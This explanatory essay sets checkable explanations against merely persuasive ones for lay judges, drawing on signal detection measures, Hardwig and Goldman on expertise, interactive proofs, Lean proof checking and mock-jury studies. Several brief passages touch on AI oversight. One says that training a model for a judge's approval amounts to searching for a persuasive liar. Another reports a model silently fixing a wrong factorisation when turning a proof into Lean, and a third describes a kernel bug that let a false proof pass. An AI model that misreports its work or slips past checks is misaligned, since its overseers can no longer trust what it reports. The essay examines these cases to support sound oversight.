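# Explanations that let non-experts check a claim, and explanations that only persuade

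## What makes an explanation checkable and not just persuasive?

An explanation is what a speaker offers to show a listener why a claim is true. Explanations matter most when listeners cannot work out the answer themselves, as with jurors hearing forensic scientists, patients hearing doctors, and the many people who now put questions to AI models. Some explanations help these listeners tell right claims from wrong ones, while others only make them more likely to accept a claim, whether or not it is right. Psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists all study this difference, and much of their work relies on the same few measures of how well people judge claims.

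The number 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is not prime. Someone could explain this by saying that numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1, with p itself prime, are rarely prime. They could add that the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that this one must have factors, and that specialists accept the result. All of that is true, but a reader who doesn't know number theory can check it only by consulting another authority. With a different name and date, the same explanation would be just as persuasive for the false claim that 2⁶¹ − 1 is not prime.

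In 1903, without saying a word, Frank Nelson Cole showed the American Mathematical Society that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime. He calculated the number on one side of the blackboard and 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 on the other, and the results matched. Anyone who can do long multiplication can repeat this. Nobody can do the same for 2⁶¹ − 1, because it is prime and no two smaller whole numbers multiply to give it.

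A lay judge is a person, or a weaker AI model standing in for one, who must decide whether a claim is correct without the expertise to work it out alone. A checkable explanation makes the judge more likely to accept the claim if it is correct and to reject it if it is wrong. A merely persuasive explanation makes the judge more likely to accept the claim, by about the same amount whether it is correct or wrong. Computer scientists have strict versions of the two requirements for checkability. Completeness means that an explainer can get the judge to accept correct claims, and soundness means that no explainer can get the judge to accept a wrong one.

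An explanation is checkable only if the check can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this condition for tests of verbal descriptions of what goes on inside an AI model, because a check that could never refute a description would count in favour of almost any description. Cole's multiplication could have come out wrong, but it is hard to say what a lay reader could have found that would count against the paragraph about Lucas.

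Whether an explanation lets a reader check a claim depends on the claim and the reader as well as the explanation's format. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares two AI answers that each come with a highlighted passage of text. A highlighted sentence naming Ulm is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born, if the source is trustworthy. But a highlighted sentence praising a film's special effects doesn't show whether the review is favourable, since the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

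Some checks can confirm a claim but not refute it. A path drawn through a maze proves that a route exists, but a path that runs into a wall does not prove that there is none. Likewise, if the multiplication in an explanation like Cole's fails, the reader loses that reason to believe the number is composite but does not learn that it is prime.

### Measuring the judge

Both definitions concern what happens over many claims, some correct and some wrong, so a reader cannot tell from a single explanation which kind it is. Suppose a lay judge hears 100 claims, 70 of them correct. The judge hears them with no explanations, then with persuasive ones, then with checkable ones. The figures are invented, and any half-claims in the counts are averages.

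| | No explanation | Persuasive | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims accepted, of 70 | 49 (70%) | 66.5 (95%) | 63 (90%) |
| Wrong claims accepted, of 30 | 12 (40%) | 27 (90%) | 4.5 (15%) |
| Overall accuracy | 67% | 69.5% | 88.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 52.5% | 87.5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.36 | 2.32 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.14 | −1.46 | −0.12 |

Overall accuracy is the share of all 100 verdicts that are right. With no explanation, the judge rightly accepts 49 claims and rejects 18 of the 30 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 67%. With persuasive explanations, the judge rightly accepts 66.5 claims and rejects 3 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 69.5%. Accuracy rises because correct claims are more common, so the gain of 17.5 correct claims outweighs the loss of 15 caught errors. A judge who accepted all 100 claims unread would score 70%, slightly better than the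 persuaded judge.

The distortion grows as more of the explainer's claims are correct. With these acceptance rates, persuasion raises overall accuracy whenever more than two thirds of the claims are correct. If 90 of the 100 were correct, the persuaded judge would score 86.5% and the judge with checkable explanations 89.5%, even though the persuaded judge would accept nine in ten wrong claims and the other judge about one in seven. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a model that is right 90% of the time, since a rater who accepts all its answers is 90% accurate. The paper's score for explanations, v_bal, gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones.

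Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct claims a judge accepts and the share of wrong claims the judge rejects, so both count equally. Guessing at random would score 50%. The persuaded judge accepts 95% of correct claims but rejects only 10% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52.5%. The judge with checkable explanations accepts 90% of correct claims and rejects 85% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%.

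Balanced accuracy still mixes two things. One is discrimination, which is how well a judge separates correct claims from wrong ones. The other is the judge's general readiness to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, pulls them apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard account. Each claim strikes the judge as more or less convincing, correct claims strike the judge as more convincing on average, and the two groups overlap. The judge accepts every claim that lies above some threshold, called the criterion. The hit rate H is the share of correct claims accepted, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong claims accepted. Then

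d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. The measure d′ is the distance between the average correct claim and the average wrong claim, as the judge experiences them. At zero the judge cannot tell them apart. A negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting.

With no explanation, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′, the difference between them, is 0.78. With persuasive explanations, d′ is 1.645 − 1.282, or 0.36. With checkable ones, it is 1.282 + 1.036, or 2.32. Checkable explanations make the judge better at telling true claims from false ones but barely change the criterion, so the judge is about as inclined to accept claims as before. Persuasive explanations lower the criterion by more than a standard deviation, so the judge accepts both true and false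 claims more readily.

The explanations made the judge more lenient, but they also lowered d′, making the judge worse at telling correct claims from wrong ones. If d′ had stayed at 0.78, a judge who accepted 95% of correct claims would have accepted about 81% of wrong ones, rather than the 90% in the example.

Influences on judges often change only the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also give the conditions under which d′ is unaffected by the judge's bias: both groups of claims must be normally distributed, with equal spread. Yes-or-no verdicts can't show whether those conditions hold, though graded ratings can, so a d′ estimated from yes-or-no verdicts depends on assuming that they do.

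Studies in this area often also measure overreliance, which means accepting an adviser's answer when it is wrong. In the table, overreliance rises from 40% to 90% with persuasive explanations and falls to 15% with checkable ones. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measures a narrower version, in which people abandon their own choice for an AI system's wrong one. Among participants new to AI, written explanations seemed the most convincing, whether or not the system was right.

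Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by the outcome of each case. If an AI system is right 99.999% of the time and a human 60%, deferring to the AI is sensible even though it will occasionally be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the human. That seems right as a standard for when to defer. The overreliance rate instead measures whether explanations help people notice the errors that do occur.

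Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated judge can still be bad at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. If 70 of 100 claims are correct, a judge who gives every claim a 70% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated but cannot pick out a single error.

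### The same pattern in real judges

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the 100-claim example on 14 AI models that can read images. Each model judged whether a proposed answer to a question about a picture was correct. The answers stayed the same while the explanations changed. On average, a plain justification cut the rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for correct ones. The criterion moved clearly towards acceptance, by 0.39, while d′ showed no clear change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and it rose for one judge, Gemma 3-27B, even though that model caught fewer errors.

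Those justifications closely fit the definition of merely persuasive. Their content still mattered, because all 14 judges became more inclined to reject answers when Cai and colleagues attached an explanation taken from a different question. The models evidently detected whether the text supported the answer much better than whether the picture supported the text. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, differed from the average and rejected more wrong answers with plausible explanations than without.

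Results from human studies can be harder to classify. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave high-school graduates hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Adding a one-sided justification raised these figures to 74.0% and 58.0%. When people instead saw arguments for and against the answer, the figures were 67.7% and 46.9%. The paper concludes that only this two-sided format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong.

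The paper's figures do not quite support that. People who saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produced on the way to its answer, accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones. This gives a d′ of 0.57, against 0.54 for the two-sided arguments, 0.44 for the one-sided justification and 0.16 for the answer alone. The trace helped people recognise right answers but not reject wrong ones, so it falls somewhere between the two definitions. Each group had only 25 people, and each percentage is based on roughly a hundred judgements, so differences of a few points mean little.

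### Understanding, faithfulness and truth

A reader can feel that an explanation has helped them understand a claim without being able to check it. The paragraph about Lucas gives some sense of why one should expect 2⁶⁷ − 1 to have factors, but Cole's multiplication is the better check, even though it gives no such sense. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided justifications were rated helpful most often, in 83.0% of responses, although a different model had written them after the answer was given. The actual reasoning traces were rated helpful least often, in 56.5% of responses.

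*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a similar gap between users' attitudes toward explanations and their use of them. Users welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but neither their acceptance of the system's advice nor their confidence changed significantly. The paper interprets this to mean that the explanations reassured users, who did not weigh them as evidence. Ratings of helpfulness or trust therefore cannot replace a count of the errors users catch.

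Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers who study AI explanations usually follow Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 distinction between the two. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the reasoning text of language models is often plausible without being reliably faithful, because it can read like a derivation while leaving out factors that shaped the answer.

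Checkability is a third property. Cole said that finding the factors had taken "three years of Sundays". The multiplication on the blackboard showed nothing of that search, but the audience didn't need to see it to check the answer. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, being able to verify an answer matters more than having a faithful explanation. They also note that all the numerical weights of a large linear model would faithfully account for its prediction, but no reader could use them to judge whether the prediction was right.

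Faithfulness matters more when the question is about the system itself. If a program that reads lung scans bases a diagnosis on a mark outside the lung, its developers need to know, even if the diagnosis is correct.

Checkability also doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A correct claim can come with an explanation that nobody can test, or with a bad one. Fok and Weld warn that a reader who finds the flaw in a bad explanation may then wrongly reject a right answer. An explanation of a false claim can still help the reader by exposing the mistake. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported sometimes spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

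### Why persuasion is not the fault

Persuasion isn't bad in itself, but it becomes a problem when an explanation would have been about as convincing if the claim were wrong. A lay judge has to believe a true claim to benefit from it, and the judge with no explanations rejected 21 of the 70 correct claims. If those claims had been sound medical advice, rejecting them would have done real harm. The checkable explanations were also persuasive, raising acceptance of correct claims from 70% to 90%. Cole's audience was by all accounts thoroughly persuaded too, and gave him a standing ovation.

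That matters a good deal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The supervisor is then a lay judge whose main contribution is approval. Developers also use verdicts from human and automated judges to evaluate and train models. Fok and Weld doubt that people exercise meaningful oversight if explanations have taught them to trust a superior system blindly. Of the 100 claims, 70% are correct. Among those the persuaded judge approves, 71% are correct, so the approval carries almost no information. With checkable explanations, 93% of approved claims are correct.

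## Can someone without expertise check an expert at all?

The judge who caught 85% of the wrong claims with checkable explanations was hypothetical. Philosophers have long doubted that real experts can give laypeople anything they could check that reliably.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig points out that people believe many things without having the evidence themselves, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A layperson has not done the research behind such a belief and usually could not. They may also be unable to judge the quality of the research or follow how it supports the conclusion. But they can still have good reason to think that the expert has good reasons for the belief. Hardwig considers this a rational basis for belief, though it is evidence about the expert and does not strengthen the case for the claim.

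Questioning an expert is of limited help to a layperson. A patient may raise a decisive objection to a diagnosis, but only someone with medical training can tell that it is decisive. A patient who asks other doctors about the first one then relies on them too. Hardwig concludes that where there are experts, a rational layperson should usually defer to them. The main exception is when there is evidence about the expert as a person, such as that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such charges matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself.

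Experts are laypeople too, even within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events in a particle detector to find the 47 they wanted. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

### Two experts who disagree

Deferring to experts doesn't help when they contradict each other. Hardwig thinks that a layperson who can't rank the experts must suspend belief or pick a side on some non-rational basis. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks whether a novice could still be justified in trusting one of two rival experts more than the other.

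Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and a novice cannot tell whether it is true. A statement is exoteric if a novice can find out whether it is true. In a trial over a drug's side effects, a juror could learn who paid for a study, but probably not whether its statistical model suited the data. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a novice would also struggle to judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

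Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might have about two rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice who can assess an argument's premises, and how well they support the conclusion, can have what Goldman calls direct justification for believing the conclusion. When assessing the premises takes expertise, the novice can only watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign that the first has more expertise. The novice has to infer from the performance that this expert knows more, and from that, that the expert is probably right. Quick, smooth answers are even weaker evidence, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

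Other experts' agreement counts as evidence only if they would have noticed a mistake. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises a novice's confidence from 50% to 80%. A second expert with the same record who judges independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, raising it to 94%. But if the second expert repeats the first one's opinion 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, the factor is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the novice's confidence stays at 80%, however many such experts agree. Credentials have a similar weakness, since they also rest on the agreement of people already in the field.

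An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap is a reason to be suspicious of company-funded reports, though companies may also choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. An outsider cannot tell from the gap which of the favourable reports are wrong.

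Goldman thinks that track records may be the best of the five sources, because a claim that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who has seen many of an astronomer's predictions come true has good reason to trust the next one, without having learned any astronomy. A novice can likewise judge a repairer by whether the air conditioners work again. Jurors, however, can't gather the track records of the witnesses they hear, and in some fields the answer never becomes clear to outsiders.

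Four of these sources are evidence about the expert rather than the claim, and for most novices the arguments are too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, calls it extremely unpromising for novices to assess the disputed issue themselves, because the experts are better trained. But computer scientists have shown that novices can assess some kinds of claim themselves.

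### Checking can be cheaper than finding

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve. Someone who has never solved one can check a filled-in grid in a few minutes by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. A single repeated digit proves the solution wrong. The check works just as well if the grid comes from a known liar. The gap between solving and checking time widens on larger grids, because checking time grows roughly in step with the number of squares, while solving time can grow exponentially with every known general method.

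A filled-in grid proves that a puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows of an equally short proof that works for every large puzzle without one. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, which can settle claims that no solution exists. The judge, usually called the verifier, has limited computing power but can ask questions and toss coins. The explainer, or prover, can have unlimited computing power and may lie.

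A standard illustration uses a colour-blind judge and two balls that look identical to the judge. The explainer says that one is red and the other green. No description of the colours would help, but the judge can run a test:

1. The judge holds up one ball in each hand, then puts both behind their back.
2. The judge secretly tosses a coin, swaps the balls if it lands heads, and leaves them if it lands tails.
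3. The judge holds up the balls again and asks whether they were swapped.
4. After 20 rounds, the judge accepts the claim only if every answer was right.

If the colours differ, an explainer with normal vision gets every answer right, so the test is complete. If the colours are the same, nothing the explainer sees depends on the coin, and any strategy has a one-in-two chance of being right in each round. The chance of 20 right answers in a row is then 1 in 1,048,576, so the test is sound apart from that error. The judge's balanced accuracy is 75% after one round and above 99.9999% after 20, although the judge still can't see the colours.

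The usual formal definition allows some error on both sides:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, there is an explainer who gets the judge to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, every explainer gets the judge to accept with probability at most 1/3.

Repeating the procedure and taking the majority verdict makes the chances of rejecting a true claim and of accepting a false one as small as desired. A judge can easily achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

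Completeness requires only one explainer who succeeds, whereas soundness must hold for every explainer, including those who know the judge's habits and exploit them. The judge needs this because they cannot tell in advance which explainers are dishonest, and a guarantee that held only for honest ones would fail when someone was trying to pass off a false claim. An experiment measures how often judges accept wrong claims only from the explainers it includes. A low rate is encouraging, but a better liar might fool judges much more often, and training an AI model to win a judge's approval is in effect a search for such a liar.

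Soundness also depends on conditions the judge may overlook. The explainer can pass with two red balls if a mirror behind the judge shows the swaps or if one ball has a scratch. The test establishes only that the explainer can tell the balls apart, and the judge infers that the colours differ.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a judge with modest computing power can use an interactive proof to check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if settling it would take astronomically long. But the claim must be mathematically precise, and "this chemical caused this cancer" is not. Researchers have since adapted the idea to AI by training models to write solutions that weaker models can check and by having two models debate before a judge.

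### Evidence that speakers can show or withhold

Economists reached another hopeful result by studying speakers who can't lie but can keep quiet. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and can show buyers a certificate of it that nobody can forge. If buyers assume that a product without a certificate is average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better will show theirs. Silence then means a quality of 5 or less, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 also gain by showing theirs. The reasoning repeats until only a seller with a 1 has no reason to show a certificate. Buyers who assume the worst about silence therefore learn the quality of every product. Paul Milgrom proved a general version of this in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

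Milgrom and John Roberts applied the idea to a setting more like a courtroom in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). A judge can reach the right decision by hearing from only one interested party if the judge is sceptical, knows what that party wants and knows what information it could have shown. A less sophisticated judge can still reach the right decision if rival parties have sufficiently opposed interests, because whenever the judge is about to make a wrong decision, a party that would prefer the right one can produce the evidence for it.

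All this assumes that the judge can read the certificate. If they can't, a seller with a 3 can hand over a 400-page report and say it shows an 8 instead of keeping quiet. The judge could assume the worst about any document they can't follow, but that would trade completeness for soundness, because a seller with a genuine 8 would lose too. A rival might point to the page that reveals the 3, but if the judge can't understand that page either, they are back to choosing between two experts who contradict each other.

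The other assumptions are also doubtful when the judge is a layperson. A judge can learn something from a speaker's silence only by knowing what the speaker could have shown, and a juror rarely knows which tests a laboratory might have run. A party may also be silent because it couldn't afford a study.

### Proof checkers

Formal proof checkers come closest to providing a certificate that needs no expert reader. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so the result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or motives. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result, the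 same point Hardwig makes about the physicists.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean. A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code. If OpenAI had written the faulty argument in Lean, Lean's proof-checking kernel should have rejected it.

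Even when a proof passes, readers need to know what it proves. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because compiling shows only that a statement is well formed. Lean would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that happens to be true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because its proof would pass.

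Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that the code did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A lay reader told that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily miss the difference. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

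People who know Lean can usually compare the two statements quickly. An exception is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom's system has proved. Its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent's translations of 227 university-level statements into Lean. The output compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages made many more translations compile, but nearly half of that gain came from translations the judges did not accept. Newer models do far better. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements, a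 review by other AI models found only 4 real errors among the 54 translations that one of the judges had rejected.

A Lean proof may also leave the written explanation unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model corrected the factors without noting the change and returned a valid proof. A reader who took the Lean proof as support for the English argument would have learned a false factorisation. Bastounis and colleagues also found differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One estimate needs four extra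 derivatives in the written proof and five in the Lean code. They say that the Lean code doesn't confirm each step of the written proof, but not that the written proof is wrong.

A certificate doesn't have to help anyone understand why a claim is true. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to compile the proof, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nobody could learn why the theorem is true by reading that much code.

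The kernel itself can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed an out-of-date version of a second, independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble, since its author knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later de Moura described several such cases. An AI system at OpenAI had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and the second checker caught all of them. By October Lean shipped with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with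 Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them comes with a formal proof of its own consistency.

A checker can also lack completeness, meaning that it rejects some correct proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a Lean-based system that checks proofs written in ordinary language. The system seldom passed a flawed proof, but it marked 15 of 56 fully correct ones as wrong or incomplete.

Xena recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof. *The Footprint Moved* (2026), from the website Artificial Wasteland, summarizes them: whether the code states what the text claims, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it. The website applied these questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the website's pages went beyond what the files proved.

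Software can answer the last three questions for a layperson, but answering the first still takes a reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics. The layperson must trust that reader, as Hardwig would expect, but for much less than before, often only a few lines. Several people can independently compare those lines with the English claim. Their agreement then counts as some evidence by Goldman's test, because each could have caught a mistake that the others missed.

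## How well do jurors judge expert testimony, and what helps them?

Jurors who hear a DNA analyst or a psychologist testify have no tool like Lean to check the testimony. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 Daubert decision, American judges must first decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear about. But Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, cite an experiment in which only 17% of judges admitted valid scientific testimony, and judges without scientific training tended to favour a flawed version. Jurors therefore have to do much of the evaluation themselves. Most of what psychologists know about how they do it comes from mock trials, in which volunteers read, hear or watch a case and give a verdict.

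### Sensitivity and scepticism

When an expert tells jurors that eyewitnesses can be wrong, jurors may get better at judging which witnesses to doubt, or they may doubt all witnesses more. The psychologists Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod and Hedy Dexter drew this distinction between sensitivity and scepticism in 1989. More sensitive jurors convict less often when the witness had a poor view of the crime but not when the view was good, while more sceptical jurors convict less often in both cases. An experiment can therefore tell the two apart only if it includes both strong and weak evidence. In signal detection theory, greater sensitivity raises d′, which measures how well jurors distinguish strong evidence from weak, while scepticism only moves the criterion, which is how much evidence they need to convict.

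Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, ran such an experiment with 411 British adults, who read a murder case loosely based on Sam Hallam's. A jury convicted Hallam in 2005, largely on eyewitness evidence, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2012. In the strong version, two witnesses independently linked the defendant to the attack straight after it happened. In the weak version, one witness named him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first. All eight memory researchers who read the weak version would have acquitted him.

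Some participants first read a short warning from the judge that honest and convincing witnesses can be mistaken. Others read a longer "training" direction, which described experiments on false memories and explained how such memories form. A third group read neither. In the table, a guilty verdict counts as a hit in the strong case and a false alarm in the weak one.

| | No direction | Training direction |
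|---|---|---|
| Guilty verdicts, strong evidence | 72.1% | 73.3% |
| Guilty verdicts, weak evidence | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.18 | 0.05 |

The training direction cut convictions on weak evidence by more than 17 percentage points and left convictions on strong evidence almost unchanged. This suggests only tentatively that the direction helped participants tell weak evidence from strong, because when Helm tested whether its effect differed between the two versions, the result fell short of statistical significance (p = .096). Participants also read the direction before the evidence, whereas English judges usually give theirs afterwards.

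The short warning did not significantly change verdicts. Helm argues that such warnings give jurors conclusions but no reason to abandon their own beliefs about memory, which are often wrong. In an American telephone survey of 1,838 people, 63% agreed that memory works like a video camera, a view that none of 73 experts shared. The training direction did change some beliefs. Of the participants who received it, 70.9% agreed that witnesses sometimes pick out someone they have seen in another setting, compared with 48.6% of those who did not.

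### What jurors go by when the content is hard

Psychologists who study persuasion have long thought that people who can't follow an argument, or don't care to, rely on cues about the speaker instead. In 1996 Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel tested this with a videotaped trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had made the plaintiff ill. An expert with impressive credentials was more persuasive than one with modest credentials, but only when the testimony was full of complex language. When jurors could follow the testimony, they relied mainly on its content.

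Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) note in *The Message or the Messenger* that the few studies to vary the complexity of an expert's language have found no consistent advantage for simpler testimony, so plain testimony may not be more persuasive. Cooper's result is about what jurors rely on, which matters more than persuasiveness for whether they can catch a bad argument.

Jurors can understand a description of a study and still miss its flaws. In 2009 Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave 248 jury-eligible adults a trial summary in which an expert described a study. Some read about a sound study, and others read about one that had no control group, had a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result), or was run by a researcher who could have influenced the outcome. Jurors rated the study without a control group lower than the sound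 one, but they did not mark down the other two flawed studies.

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) cites research in which the validity of an expert's study influenced only jurors with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard.

Jurors do better when someone spells out the facts that bear on an expert's reliability. Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, gave 218 jury-eligible Americans the testimony of a psychologist who predicted that a convicted murderer would be violent again. The better expert had interviewed the man for 15 hours and had a record of 90–94% accuracy, and independent specialists agreed with the opinion. The worse one had interviewed him for 30 minutes, had no tested record, and was backed only by a law enforcement official working on the case. Participants rated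 the better expert about 23 points higher on a 100-point scale of persuasiveness.

Jurors also rated a warm, modest expert about 13 points higher than a cold, arrogant one, and the difference was about as large for the bad expert as for the good one. Likeability therefore made experts more persuasive without helping jurors tell good from bad. A likeable bad expert scored 62.7, not far below the 72.8 of a disagreeable good one. Neither quality nor likeability significantly changed how many jurors chose the death penalty.

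Most of the facts that separated these two experts were exoteric in Goldman's sense. Anyone can see that 30 minutes is less than 15 hours, or that a police colleague is not an independent specialist. A confound is harder to spot, because the juror has to think of an explanation that nobody in court has mentioned.

Experts in real trials do not always give jurors enough information to judge their testimony. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* (Martire and van Golde, 2026) examined the reports and testimony of 11 experts in an Australian murder case that ended in a conviction in 2013. All 11 gave their conclusions and some basis for them, and ten described relevant training. Only three gave any information about how well they performed the task, and only one about whether other experts would agree. Some of the information on performance came out under cross-examination, when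 a bloodstain analyst classified stains on the witness stand and then conceded that some earlier classifications had been wrong. Jurors in that trial who looked for a track record, as Goldman would advise, would have found little information. The audit covers one old case, so it cannot show how common such gaps are.

Jurors may also recognise better testimony without acting on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated testimony based on research as stronger than two kinds based on clinical intuition, but these ratings did not consistently carry over into their verdicts. Participants also rated intuition-based testimony higher when it invoked a named syndrome.

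### When jurors feel they understand

In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented discoveries, such as glowing rocks, without explaining them. Participants thought they understood a discovery better when they were told that scientists understood it. Sloman and Rabb called this the community of knowledge effect. It disappeared when participants were told that the scientists' explanation was not accessible to others.

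Jones and Haga repeated the experiment with 291 people, using humming stalactites and melting rocks, and found the same effect. They then tested it in a mock court hearing with 396 people. A forensic evaluator testified about a defendant's state of mind, using a fictitious technique called Cognitive Intent Imaging. Half the participants learned that the evaluator understood how the technique worked, and half learned that the evaluator did not, but none received an explanation of it.

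When the evaluator understood the technique, participants rated their own understanding of it at 2.07 out of 5, compared with 1.52 when the evaluator did not. They also gave the technique more weight as evidence, 40 points out of 100 instead of 23, and agreed with the evaluator more often. The evaluator's level of experience, either one year or more than 15, made no significant difference.

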